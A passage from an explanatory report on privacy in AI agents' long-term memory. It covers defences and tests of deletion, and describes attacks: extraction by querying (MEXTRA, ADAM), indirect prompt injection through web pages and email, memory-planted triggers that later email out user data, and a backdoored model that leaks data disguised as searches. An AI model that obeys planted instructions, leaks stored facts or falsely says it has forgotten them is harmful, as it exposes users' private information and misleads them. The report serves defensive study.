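These are averages for the two open models. The instruction cancelled the leakage that memory had added and kept most of memory's benefit. Anonymising the summaries reduced leakage slightly more but lowered coherence by a full point. The strictest filter reduced leakage the most, but the assistant's replies were no better than those of an assistant without memory.

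Even with the instruction, more than half of the attributes could still be inferred, because users reveal a lot without being asked. The instruction also covered census attributes, not allergies. A designer who extended it to all health information would need to make an exception for Ruth's peanut allergy, which the agent should mention even when she doesn't.

Instructions have worked less well for messages to other people. When Mireshghallah and colleagues gave GPT-5 stricter privacy instructions, it revealed fewer improper facts but also left out more of the necessary ones. Yang and colleagues tried five remedies on the records from A-Mem:

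| Remedy | Cases disclosed | Tasks completed | Answers refusing all or part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 20.1% | 7.2% |
| Privacy instruction | 13.2% | 20.2% | 2.6% |
| Masking or generalising personal details | 0% | 5.2% | 26.9% |
| Replacing shared names and codes | 5.6% | 19.2% | 14.1% |
| Retrieving only one record | 0% | 13.2% | 9.0% |
| A second model edits the answer | 0% | 27.8% | 7.9% |

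The privacy instruction made almost no difference here. With MemGPT, it cut disclosure from 11.1% to 5.9%, but refusals rose from 10.0% to 18.8%. Masking prevented disclosure by removing details the tasks needed.

The editing model seems to have no downside, but it received a description of what each task permitted. A real product would have to determine that itself, which is the hard part of contextual integrity. The rise in completed tasks also came mainly from tasks whose criteria required leaving out unrelated personal details. Average completion did not improve in the same way on tasks judged by their content.

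### Showing the model less

A model cannot reveal a record it never receives. Liu proposes attaching to each record the set of people who were present when the agent recorded it. Before the program gives a record to the model, it checks that everyone in the current conversation belongs to that set:

V ⊆ A

where V is the set of people in the current conversation and A is the record's audience. If Ruth mentioned her diagnosis in private, the program would not supply it in a group chat with Nora. Something said in a chat with both Nora and her manager would be available later in a chat with Nora alone. If the program cannot tell who is present, it supplies only public records.

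The program kept forbidden facts out of the model's context in all 79 synthetic scenarios, including the 16 in which it had to fall back on public records. This result follows from the rule, so it mainly confirms that the program applied it correctly. Liu did not measure how helpful the answers were and accepts that the rule blocks some harmless uses. For example, if Ruth told Nora and her manager about the peanut allergy in separate conversations, the agent could not use either record in a chat with both, even though both already know about it.

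The rule also does not solve the problem of the two letters. When Ruth drafts a letter in a private chat, she is the only person present, so the model receives the whole store and could still include her diagnosis in the letter to her landlord. A designer could count the recipient as present, but the rule would then withhold the diagnosis from the letter to her doctor too, since the doctor was not there when Ruth mentioned it. Audience separation therefore suits an agent that takes part in several conversations better than one that writes to new people. The section on testing accuracy, cost and privacy together covers tests of recall rules across whole systems.

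It also requires records that a program can check one by one. In Liu's system, a summary that combines facts from several conversations has no single audience, so the program shows it only to the owner. The short, constantly rewritten profiles described earlier would have the same problem.

A milder approach gives the model every record but groups them by area of life. Hannoon and colleagues had a model sort memories under eleven headings, such as health, finance and housing. In a second version, the model could also add its own headings. This version reduced intrusion on PersistBench by an average of 8.8 percentage points, and failures to use a helpful memory fell from 23.3% to 20.7%. A similarity threshold cut intrusion further, to 24.4%, but the model then missed most of the helpful memories, as in the earlier PersistBench results.

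Grouping costs little, but it did not prevent most of the intrusion. The test cases had at most about 16 memories each, far fewer than Ruth's store would hold. Her allergy and her diagnosis would also both come under "health", so the headings would not separate the allergy, which a restaurant needs to know about, from the diagnosis, which it should never receive.

### Training for discretion, and training it away

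A developer with access to the model's parameters can train it to make these distinctions. *It Takes Two* (2026) presents a method called SELFCI, which starts from synthetic tasks with labels for what to share and what to withhold. The model first writes reasons for each label. The same model then acts as two teachers, one that also reads the reasons for sharing and one that reads the reasons for withholding. Training adjusts the model to minimise

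λ × D(model, sharing teacher) + (1 − λ) × D(model, withholding teacher)

where D measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from a teacher's, and λ sets the balance. This favours wording that both teachers find likely. Suppose the next word in the landlord's letter could start a sentence about the boiler or one about the diagnosis. The sharing teacher gives these words probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the withholding teacher 95% and 5%. With λ at 0.5, the target is proportional to √(0.60 × 0.95) and √(0.40 × 0.05), which comes to 84% for the boiler and 16% for the diagnosis.

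Qwen3-4B's score for withholding unnecessary details rose from 32.9% to 82.2%, while its score for including the needed ones fell from 75.3% to 69.3%. The share of responses that did both rose from 26.0% to 57.3%. The skill carried over only partly to a separate test with agents that use tools, where leaks fell from 41.0% to 32.5% with almost no change in helpfulness.

On CIMemories, a related version of the model had improperly revealed about 26% of facts after 48 tasks. With SELFCI, the rate stayed below 5%. That is the largest improvement of any remedy on this test, but the violation rate does not measure whether the messages still contained the necessary information. The method also depends on clearly labelled synthetic examples, and the researchers tested it only on models with at most 8 billion parameters. They judged only final responses, so the model might still reveal private facts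 through tool calls or write them into new memories.

Training for other purposes can have the opposite effect. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning (further training on new examples) can make a model worse at judging what information belongs in which setting. Its tests included CIMemories. In one example, a model trained to be more helpful brought up an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Such training need not involve private information, so a developer could weaken the model's discretion without noticing. A team that fine-tunes the model behind Ruth's agent to write better letters should therefore rerun the privacy tests before releasing it.

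## Extraction by outsiders and theft from the device

The agent revealed Ruth's diagnosis by mistake in the letters to her landlord. Other people may also try to obtain it, and they have several ways to do so.

| Who | What they need | What they could get |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who can send the agent requests | An account on a shared agent, or an agent that answers outsiders | Retrieved records, a few at a time |
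| The author of a web page or email | An agent that reads it and can send data out | Whatever the agent can look up |
| The operator of a tool | A user who connects the tool | Details that the agent sends to the tool |
| Malware, or a person at the unlocked device | Access to the user's files | The whole store, if it is on the device |
| The provider | A store on its own servers | The stores of all its users |

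A locked database doesn't protect a record that the agent repeats in an answer. *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage* (2026) therefore analyses leaks by what an attacker can observe rather than by which component holds the data.

### Questioning the agent

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an outsider could extract from two agents' memories just by sending requests. One agent answered questions about hospital records, and the other shopped online. Each had 200 earlier user requests in its memory and retrieved similar ones as examples when a new request arrived. The attack, MEXTRA, induced the agent to include those examples in its output. With 30 attack requests, it recovered 50 of the 200 stored requests from the hospital agent and 26 from the shopping agent.

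The number of records retrieved per request, k, limits how fast such an attack can work. In n requests, an attacker can obtain at most

n × k

records. The hospital agent retrieved four per request, so 30 requests could have returned 120 different records at most. The attack got fewer, partly because different requests often retrieve the same records. It recovered more when k was larger, when the store held more records, and when the search compared spelling instead of meaning.

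Lyu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ADAM*, reduced the wasted requests. Their attack estimates what kinds of records the store contains and chooses its next request where that estimate is most uncertain. Entropy is a standard measure of this uncertainty:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of each possible outcome. If an attacker is 95% sure that a request will return only familiar records, the entropy is 0.29. If the chance is 50%, the entropy is 1, so that request should teach the attacker more.

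ADAM's developers report success rates of up to 100%. In Wizwand's *Data Extraction Attack on Agent Memory on EhrAgent (test)*, a table of published results for the hospital agent, ADAM scores 76 to 82 with four language models and MEXTRA scores 45 to 55. In Wizwand's *Data Extraction Attack on Agent Memory on ReAct (test)*, which covers another agent, ADAM scores 70 to 81 and MEXTRA 36 to 40. The tables call the score "equality" without defining it, so readers can compare the two attacks but can't tell what share of a store either one recovered.

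The hospital and shopping agents in MEXTRA kept requests from many users in one memory, so one user could extract another's. A stranger normally can't question Ruth's private agent, but could if the agent answered messages for her. Even then, the attack depends on seeing the stored records. When Li and colleagues tried ADAM on agents whose records an outsider couldn't access, its F1 score was 0.002. Their own method, described in the previous section, doesn't need to see the records because it relies only on the agent's choices.

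A larger k also helps an attacker extract records from a personal chat history. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid random codes in 500 histories from LongMemEval and then tried to make the agent repeat them. With raw messages in memory and Gemma 3 12B as the model, raising k from 1 to 6 increased accuracy on the users' own questions from 46% to 66%, but the share of codes extracted also rose, from 47% to about 90%.

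### Planting text where the agent will read it

An attacker who can't question the agent can put instructions in a web page or email and wait for the agent to read them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It can work because the model receives the user's request and the page or email as text in the same context window, and may follow instructions from either.

In July, Paul got Claude's ordinary chat assistant to send his name, his employer and the answers to his security questions to an outside server, while the visible conversation looked harmless (*The Memory Heist*, 2026). Claude receives a short summary of the user in every conversation and can search the full chat history. Paul considers the memory system itself secure and attributes the weakness to its combination with web browsing. A tool that only reads web pages can still send data out, because each page request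 reaches the site's operator. Tencent's *Why AI Agent’s Memory Becomes Attacker’s Data Goldmine* (2026) describes the same kind of attack and a scanner that checks agents for it.

Memory also makes delayed attacks possible. In *Trojan Hippo*, Piet, Das and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated email assistant that stores a hidden instruction when it reads an attacker's email. Nothing visible happens until the user mentions money, health, tax, legal matters or identity documents, perhaps weeks later. The assistant then emails the attacker what the user has said. If Ruth's agent had stored such an instruction, her next question about her diagnosis could activate it.

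The researchers used a program to improve each attack email, then tested the improved email on conversations the program had not used. The attacks' success rate reached 100% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 85% with GPT-5-mini, and some attacks still worked after 100 harmless sessions. The attackers in these tests knew the agent's instructions and memory design, so the results describe a bad case. *Bad Memory* (2026) found that how often attacks through memory succeeded, and how long the planted text lasted, varied widely with the system, the model and the attacker's goal.

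Newer models remain vulnerable. *Is it my preference?* (2026) planted posts in online communities that agents read. With one memory system, the attack obtained private data in 50% of cases with GPT-5.6 Luna, 57% with GPT-5.6 Terra and 74% with Qwen3.8-Max.

### A tool that collects what it receives

Providers usually keep each user's records separate, but the agent has to send some of them to outside tools. For example, a restaurant-booking service needs to know about Ruth's peanut allergy. A dishonest operator, or someone who has taken over the service, can collect everything the agent sends and try to make it send more.

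*Isolated but Exposed* (2026) tested an attack of this kind that continues across several sessions and extracts different parts of the memory. The attack recovered 80.0% of the records when the attacker could trigger it without limit and 47.0% with only 20 triggers. Separating users did not prevent this, because the agent was sending the user's own records to a tool it was allowed to use. Where users signed in to the tool, the attacker could also link the records to a particular person.

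### Why embeddings are not anonymous

If a designer deletes the text of old records and keeps only their embeddings, a thief with the same embedding model can still test guesses about the text, because an embedding has to preserve meaning for the search to work. In the earlier example, Ruth's allergy record had the embedding (0.8, 0.6). The thief could compute the embedding of "Ruth is allergic to peanuts", compare it with the stored one, and get a cosine similarity of 1. "Ruth prefers trains", with the embedding (−0.8, 0.6), would score −0.28.

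Programs can also reconstruct text from its embedding without a list of guesses. In 2020 Congzheng Song and Ananth Raghunathan recovered 50% to 70% of the words in short texts, but not their order. In 2023 John Morris and colleagues trained a model that proposes a text, compares its embedding with the target and corrects the text over several rounds. It recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, and it recovered full names from embeddings of clinical notes. Longer texts were harder to reconstruct, but a typical extracted fact is shorter than 32 tokens.

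These methods require access to the embedding model. But in 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues showed that a program can translate embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one, without any matching pairs to learn from. They used the translated embeddings to infer the subject of a document and some facts about the people in it. A server that stores embeddings of Ruth's medical records therefore holds medical information about her, even if the text never left her phone.

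### Is a local store private?

If the store is kept on Ruth's computer, the provider has no copy of it. A dishonest employee at the provider, a break-in there or a court order served on the provider could then expose only what the agent had sent it. But her records would still be in one place, where other programs on the computer might read them.

In February 2026 the security company Hudson Rock reported that malware had copied files belonging to OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's computer. The files included the agent's memory files and access keys. The malware was an infostealer, a type of program that normally looks for passwords and logged-in accounts. It appears to have collected the files in a general search for valuable data, without targeting the agent's memory.

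Attackers also spread infostealers through the agent's own add-ons. In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported several harmful add-ons for OpenClaw, including two that carried infostealers for Macs. Tom's Hardware's *New AI-driven Windows malware feeds stolen data to Claude* describes malware that uses a language model to rank victims' assets by value. A thief could use a model in the same way to find the most damaging lines in a memory file.

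Malware on the device is still a danger when memory is stored in the cloud. In *Anthropic Warning*, Abdullahi (2026) reported in August that infostealers were taking over users' logged-in Claude sessions. The reported harm was that attackers used up the victims' paid allowance, but someone who controls Ruth's session can probably also open her chats and ask the assistant about her.

A small local store is also quick to steal. At an upload speed of 10 megabits a second, a one-megabyte preference file takes 0.8 seconds to send. The store of 100,000 records described earlier, with its text and uncompressed embeddings, would take about four and a half minutes. EPIC, which stores only material related to preferences, needed less than half a megabyte for its index in the main tests. Its file would omit most of what Ruth reads, but it would list her preferences in plain text and collect the passages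 related to them, information that a thief would have to search for in her full chat history.

A model can be trained to steal the user's data. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, trained openly available models to behave normally until certain ordinary words appeared in a request. The models then looked up the user's stored details and sent them out disguised as a web search. An attacker could offer such a model for download as a specialist medical assistant. Even if Ruth ran it entirely on her own laptop, it could leak her diagnosis as long as it had access to both her stored details and the internet.

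Phones offer more protection than most computers because their operating systems normally stop one app from reading another's files. On a computer, programs running under the same user account can often read each other's files. Neither device protects Ruth from a partner who knows her passcode and opens the agent.

### Storing less and separating users

Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested whether storing less would reduce extraction. They compared storing raw user messages with storing key facts or one-sentence summaries of each session. The table shows averages over three values of k.

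| What the store holds | Gemma 3 12B: correct answers | Codes extracted | GPT-4o-mini: correct answers | Codes extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw user messages | 57% | 73% | 59% | 70% |
| Key facts | 52% | 29% | 54% | 28% |
| One sentence per session | 50% | 27% | 52% | 2% |

Storing key facts cut extraction by about 60% and lowered accuracy by about five points. Once the codes were gone from the store, a larger k no longer helped the attacker. With a third model, Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell by 12 points on a smaller sample.

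The result probably overstates how well real secrets are protected. A random code is unrelated to the rest of the conversation, so a model that extracts key facts is likely to leave it out. Ruth's diagnosis is a key fact, and the same model would probably keep it. A designer who wants to exclude diagnoses has to name them explicitly, and the agent then can't use Ruth's in letters to her doctor.

For a store that several people share, Johnson, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, combine automatic labels with a fixed access rule. A language model marks each new memory as private or public. Its instructions treat personal preferences, individual schedules, health and money as private, and team meetings, deadlines and shared resources as public. User u may retrieve memory m only if

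m is public, or m is private and belongs to u

The program applies this rule inside the search index, before ranking any records, so another user's private memories are never among the candidates. Only the person who created a memory can change or delete it, even if it is public. The program checks a private memory for duplicates only against the same user's records, so the check can't reveal what someone else has stored.

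In a test with 672 synthetic interactions from 93 users, AIM assigned 96.0% of the labels correctly. The rule enforces whatever label the model has chosen, so if the model marks Ruth's diagnosis as public, every user can retrieve it. Wrongly restricting a memory only hides useful information. AIM was less reliable at deciding whether to create, read, update or delete a memory, or do nothing, in response to a message. It got 58.8% of these decisions right by the strict measure. Labelling each new memory also takes extra computation by a model.

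AIM has only two labels, so Ruth couldn't use it to share the dinner plans only with Nora. It also doesn't help when a web page tricks Ruth's own agent, because that agent has her permission to read her private records.

### Encryption and protected hardware

Encryption at rest means the device stores the records in scrambled form and needs a key to read them. Modern processors can decrypt more than a gigabyte a second, so decrypting even the uncompressed embeddings of 100,000 records would take less than a third of a second. If someone steals Ruth's phone while it is locked, and the key is well protected, the files are of little use to them.

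But the agent must decrypt the records to search them. While the device is unlocked, malware with Ruth's permissions may be able to read the same files or ask the agent for their contents. A phone that indexes new records overnight also has to keep the key available while the screen is locked, which weakens encryption when it should help most. A designer could require a fingerprint before the agent opens medical records but not before it opens food preferences. Ruth would then have to approve some requests, and the agent could not use her diagnosis in a task that runs while she is asleep.

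Encryption at rest on a provider's server protects against stolen disks, but the provider can still read the records if it holds the key. With protected hardware, often called a trusted execution environment, the processor keeps the data encrypted in the server's memory and decrypts it only inside a sealed area that the server's operator can't normally inspect. Before Ruth's phone sends anything, it checks a signed statement of which program is running there.

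In 2024 Jianwei Zhu and colleagues found that the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 processor slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7%. But Ruth has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways around such protection, some of which require physical access to the machine. The hardware also won't stop a badly designed agent inside the sealed area from following an instruction in a web page and sending out the diagnosis.

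### Limiting what tools can send

To gain anything, an attacker needs planted text to reach the model and the agent to send data out. Piet and colleagues tested a rule that blocks the sending. The program marks a session as untrusted once the agent reads an email in it, and gives the same mark to every memory written after that. A later session that retrieves a marked memory also becomes untrusted. In an untrusted session, the program blocks all tools that send email.

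This reduced successful attacks to 0% in every configuration, because an instruction that arrives by email always carries the mark. It also prevents much of what an email assistant is for. If Ruth asked the agent to read her landlord's message and reply to it, she would have to approve the reply herself.

The marks can spread, too. Suppose that a tenth of the memories in a store carry one, and that each search returns ten memories. If marked and unmarked memories are equally likely to come up, the chance that a search returns at least one marked memory is

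1 − 0.9^10

or about 65%. The agent would then be unable to send anything in most sessions that use its memory, even if Ruth had not opened an email that day. In an agent with web access, the rule would also have to cover searches and page requests, since these can carry data out.

The researchers' three milder defences limited what entered memory. In most configurations, all the defences reduced the attack's success rate to between 0% and 5%. One of the milder defences cut each memory to 80 characters so that an attacker's instruction would not fit. But Ruth's earlier record, "Ruth rejected Lotus for dinner with Nora on 18 April because it cooks in peanut oil, to which she is allergic", would then end at "peanut" and omit the allergy.

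### Adding noise

Differential privacy limits what an observer can learn from an answer by adding randomness to it. For any two possible values x and x′ of a private fact, and any answer y, the method M must satisfy

P(M(x) = y) ≤ e^ε × P(M(x′) = y)

A smaller ε makes the answer reveal less about the true value. For a yes-or-no fact, a simple method gives the true answer with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε). With ε at 1, this is 73%, so a restaurant that asked whether Ruth was allergic to peanuts would get the wrong answer 27% of the time. With ε at 5, the answer would be right 99.3% of the time, but the restaurant could be almost certain that it was true. This method is therefore of little use for allergies at any setting.

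Noise is more useful for numbers that the agent needs only roughly, such as Ruth's income when it compares flats. Even then, the agent shouldn't add new noise to each answer. If the errors are independent, averaging n answers shrinks the typical error by a factor of √n, so an outsider who asks 16 times gets an estimate about four times as accurate. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (2026) found that after 16 questions, attackers reconstructed private values four to five times as accurately with fresh noise as with a method that adds noise once and reuses the result. With the reused value, asking again revealed nothing more. However, if the first draw is far off, every later answer is wrong by the same amount.

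Adding noise can also protect embeddings. Morris and colleagues found that a small amount made their reconstructions much less accurate but hardly affected search. They didn't retrain the attack on noisy embeddings, though, and an attacker who did might recover more.

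## Inspecting, correcting and deleting what is stored

Suppose Ruth wants her diagnosis deleted from her agent's memory this week, instead of waiting for an expiry rule that may remove it eventually. She has to find and delete every record that mentions it without losing what the agent has stored about her allergy. Then she has to check that the agent can no longer produce the diagnosis when someone asks.

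### What the leading assistants let users see and change

These are the controls on offer in late 2026:

| Assistant | Users can see | Users can change | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | A summary or a list of saved memories, and the sources behind some answers | Correct or delete items, or turn memory off | The summary may omit details |
| Claude | A list of topics, each a short file | Edit or delete any topic, pause memory or reset it | Deleting a chat leaves the memories made from it |
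| Gemini | A memory summary, since November | Edit or delete items | Officially only for US adults with a paid plan |
| Copilot | A list of saved memories | Delete one or all | In the workplace version, deleting a chat leaves the memories made from it |

ChatGPT's controls are the most complicated. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT bring up a fact less often but does not delete it. If Ruth turns memory off and later turns it back on, ChatGPT may form new memories from the chats still in her history. To remove the diagnosis, she has to delete both the saved memory and the chat where she mentioned it, then look for it in archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail.

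Claude's memory changed in August. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, users can now read everything it holds, topic by topic. The older version removed deleted chats from its summary, but the new one keeps memories after the user deletes the chat they came from. On paid plans, Claude can also search past chats, so if Ruth deletes the topic but keeps the chat, a search can still find the diagnosis.

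Claude does not save sensitive topics such as health unless the user turns on a setting that allows it. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives a gluten allergy as an example of why a user might do so. With the setting off, Claude saves neither Ruth's diagnosis nor her peanut allergy. If she turns it on, Claude can save both, but it shows a notice each time, so she could delete the diagnosis at once. Claude never saves government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even on request.

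Gemini's memory summary is the newest of these tools. Keverenge (2026) found in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* that it also worked in a browser on a free account outside the US. *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (Ellis, 2026) describes it as a single window for checking what Gemini has stored about the user. Google keeps past prompts in a separate activity record, which users can review and delete.

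In Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, switching off saved memories only stops the assistant from using them. Microsoft keeps them until the user deletes them.

Anthropic includes memory in its data exports and lets users move it to another assistant. That helps Ruth if she wants to switch, but afterwards she has to clean up stored memories in two places. Many users don't reach the settings page. *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of ChatGPT in software development, found that only 12 of 20 participants were familiar with features such as Memory or Temporary Chat.

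### What ChatGPT had saved about 80 people

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined real memories from 80 recruited regular ChatGPT users, who obtained their own data under European privacy law and donated it. The files contained 2,050 memory entries from 65 of the users.

Users had asked ChatGPT to save only 84 of these entries, or 4%. It created the rest without being asked. About 28% of entries contained personal data as European law defines it, and 7% contained data from the law's specially protected categories, most often health. Just over half recorded something psychological, such as a fear of failure. At the time, OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asked.

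The 96% may be slightly too high, because the researchers detected requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", and could have missed one such as "keep in mind that I'm vegetarian". The figures for personal data are rougher, because GPT-4o classified the entries and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample of 100. The entries also come from ChatGPT's older list of separate memories, not the continually updated summary since added alongside it.

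Most entries were accurate, with 84% directly supported by what the user had said. So the typical problem for someone in Ruth's position is that the agent has stored accurate information about her without being asked.

### What users expect

*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 people in China, mostly students, about ChatGPT's memory. Some thought it lasted only for one conversation, which would give them no reason to look for a delete button. Others thought their chats went straight into the model's training data.

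Participants wanted to approve memories before the system saved them, see which ones had influenced an answer, and delete the system's conclusions about them. Some doubted that deletion worked. One could remove a memory on the screen but remained "skeptical whether it will be deleted from their database".

The sample is small and young, but a larger study suggests why such doubts matter. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), about a third of participants (116) said that privacy controls, particularly deletion, allowed them to be more open with a chatbot. If deletion doesn't work, these users have shared more because they wrongly believed they could delete it.

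### FORGETMENOT: testing five assistants

*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested whether commercial assistants' memory pages are complete and whether their delete buttons work. The researchers opened free accounts with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika, and ran about 3,800 sessions in June and July 2026. They invented two people with 83 attributes each, from names and incomes to illnesses and drug use.

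The assistants learned these attributes in one of two ways. In ordinary conversations, the invented user mentioned them while asking for help with a task. In the others, the user pasted in a text, such as an email, that contained the attributes along with words like "remember", then asked the assistant to rewrite or summarise it.

To find out what the assistants had saved, the researchers deleted the chats but kept the saved memories. They read the memory page, asked "What do you remember about me?" and then asked about each attribute in turn. After ordinary conversations, they found these shares of the 83 attributes:

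| Assistant | On the memory page | General question | Specific questions | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 31.3% | 71.1% | 80.7% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 42.2% | 48.2% | about 59% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18.1% | 34.9% | 39.8% |
| Gemini | 0% | 16.9% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 6.0% | 25.3% | 31.3% |

The column for specific questions and Replika's total are calculated from other figures in the paper. On average, specific questions recovered about twice as much as the memory page showed, a difference of 21 percentage points. Much of that gap comes from Gemini and Copilot, whose pages showed nothing. Gemini has since added its summary, but nobody has repeated the test on it.

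Claude's page and the questions each revealed the same number of attributes, but the total across methods was higher, so each method missed some that another found. A user who wants to know what an assistant has stored should therefore read the page and also ask about particular facts.

With pasted text, the share of attributes stored rose from 39.8% to 65.1% for Copilot, from 31.3% to 47.0% for Claude, from 33.7% to 44.6% for Gemini and from 80.7% to 84.3% for ChatGPT. It fell by about 12 percentage points for Replika. Claude saved no identifiers, such as phone numbers and email addresses, after ordinary conversations, but saved half of them from pasted text. The word "remember" may not explain all of these changes, because the pasted text also presented the attributes in one block instead of spreading them over a long chat. Still, Ruth could trigger the same behaviour by pasting in a letter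 from her insurer that asks her to remember her policy number.

The researchers also gave Gemini access to email and prompted it to write to an outside recipient. They counted a leak only if the email contained an attribute not mentioned in the current session. Leaks occurred in 31.9% of cases, and 59 of the 83 attributes leaked at least once, including a miscarriage and an immigration status. Some of the prompts tried to extract the information, so the rate does not apply to everyday messages. The other four assistants did not send emails by themselves in this test, so its results cannot be used to compare companies.

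### What remained 48 hours after deletion

For the last test, the researchers deleted all chats and saved memories, waited 48 hours and asked again. Besides the direct questions, they used indirect prompts, such as a task that needed the attribute or an urgent demand to complete the sentence "my income is". The table shows the share of answers that revealed the correct value:

| Assistant | Ordinary chats, direct | Ordinary chats, indirect | Pasted text, direct | Pasted text, indirect |
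|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 26.7% | 6.4% | 28.3% | 9.9% |
| Copilot | 23.8% | 13.7% | 1.9% | 2.3% |
| Replika | 13.4% | 12.1% | 17.8% | 18.2% |
| Claude | 0.6% | 0.3% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| Gemini | 0.0% | 2.9% | 7.9% | 3.9% |

ChatGPT's figure is the most worrying. Direct questions revealed 35.0% of the values when only the chats were deleted, and deleting the saved memories as well reduced this leakage by less than a quarter.

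Other results are harder to interpret. For Copilot, deleting the saved memories hardly changed the rate for information given in ordinary chats (24.8% before, 23.8% after) but almost eliminated it for information in pasted text (33.3% before, 1.9% after). The effect of deletion should not depend on how the information arrived, so deletion may have failed or been delayed on some accounts. Gemini's option to delete memories was unavailable, so the researchers followed the same steps when deleting only chats and when deleting everything. Yet direct questions after ordinary chats revealed 10.3% in the first case and nothing in the second. The test used only two invented people, so differences of this size may come from timing or chance.

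The test shows that a fact can still appear in answers 48 hours after deletion, but not that it stays permanently. OpenAI warns that deletion takes time, and when a user turns off the use of past chats, OpenAI allows up to 30 days to delete the memories drawn from them.

Another possible explanation is guessing, since an assistant told nothing about a user might still guess that the user is single or drinks alcohol. The study describes no control account that had never received the attributes. The researchers instead chose rare values and used GPT-2, an older language model, to check that they were improbable. A lucky guess is therefore unlikely for a history of ulcerative colitis but much more plausible for relationship status, and ChatGPT revealed both after deletion. Asking the same questions on a control account would have measured the rate of correct guesses, which the researchers could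 then have subtracted.

Guessing probably can't explain ChatGPT's 26.7% rate, because the direct questions asked whether ChatGPT remembered the attribute, and some of the leaked details were very specific. But guessing could account for much of a 2% or 3% rate. The results are good evidence that deletion can fail, but a weak basis for ranking the five companies.

### Asking the agent to forget

Ruth might type "Please forget my diagnosis" instead of searching through settings. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces BEMULA, a test for such requests. It contains 50 long synthetic dialogues with 135 requests to forget. A request may concern a single fact, several facts, a whole category such as everything about money, a period of time, or something the agent could infer. Some requests ask the agent to replace an old fact with a new one.

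Each dialogue has a second version in which small talk replaces the requests to forget. A system gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it could recall that fact in the second version, so a system that never stored anything cannot score well. The researchers also asked about unrelated facts and tried to extract the facts the system was asked to forget with five kinds of attack, such as role play and yes-or-no guesses.

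They tested six memory systems and full context. These are the results with GPT-5.6 Luna:

| System | Recalls the fact without a request | Forgets it on request | Keeps unrelated facts | Resists attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 84.4% | 26.8% | 73.3% | 27.6% |
| Plain retrieval | 75.9% | 14.7% | 67.3% | 12.9% |
| LangMem | 50.4% | 37.9% | 20.0% | 25.6% |
| Mem0 | 89.7% | 8.5% | 80.0% | 4.7% |
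| A-Mem | 80.4% | 33.0% | 59.3% | 24.7% |
| LightMem | 92.9% | 17.9% | 88.0% | 18.0% |
| SimpleMem | 93.3% | 16.1% | 82.7% | 18.7% |

A request passed only if the system answered every related question correctly. No system passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%) with any of the three models tested. This measure is very strict because each request involves about 15 questions on average. If its errors were independent, a system that answered each question correctly 90% of the time would pass a 15-question request only 21% of the time (0.9^15).

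In the most common failure, the fact stayed in the store. Plain retrieval cannot delete anything, so it saves "Please forget my diagnosis" as one more message about the diagnosis. SimpleMem never edits its notes after writing them. Mem0 can delete facts, but only if its model selects deletion while processing the request, which it rarely did. Even when systems accepted and returned a new value, attacks often recovered the old one.

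LangMem with GPT-5.6 Luna had the opposite problem and deleted facts that nobody had asked it to forget, including a street address. It kept only 20.0% of unrelated facts, but this figure exaggerates the problem because a fact counts as kept only if the system also recalled it in the twin dialogue, and LangMem's recall was poor there too. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, LangMem forgot 40.6% of the requested facts and kept 74.0% of the unrelated ones, the best balance in the study.

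A system gets credit on the attack score only when an attack that worked in the twin dialogue fails after the request. Attacks that never worked lower the score, so a score of 4.7% does not mean that the other 95.3% of attacks succeeded.

BEMULA tests how well software interprets conversational requests. It does not test delete buttons or direct database commands, which can be much more reliable. HEAMS, a broader test in the next section, also scores deletion. For now, when an agent tells Ruth "I've forgotten that", she should check that it has, and she should use the settings page for anything sensitive.

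### Where a deleted fact can survive

Both studies tested what an agent could still reveal. A fact can also survive in places that no question to the agent will reach.

| Place | How Ruth's diagnosis gets there | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Raw chats and logs | She mentions it in a conversation | Deleting the chat, then waiting for the logs to expire |
| Saved facts and summaries | A model extracts or condenses it | Deleting each item, or rebuilding the summary without it |
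| Embeddings and graph links | The program indexes the record | Deleting the index entries along with the text |
| Earlier versions | The store keeps superseded values | Deleting the history as well as the current value |
| Caches | The provider saves processed text for reuse | Expiry, usually after minutes or hours |
| Backups | The system copies the whole store regularly | Expiry, or destroying the key to an encrypted copy |
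| Files, apps and other assistants | She uploads the letter or exports her memory | Separate deletion in each place |
| Messages and tool requests | The agent sends it to someone | Only the recipient can delete it |
| Model parameters | The provider trains a model on her chats | Usually retraining |

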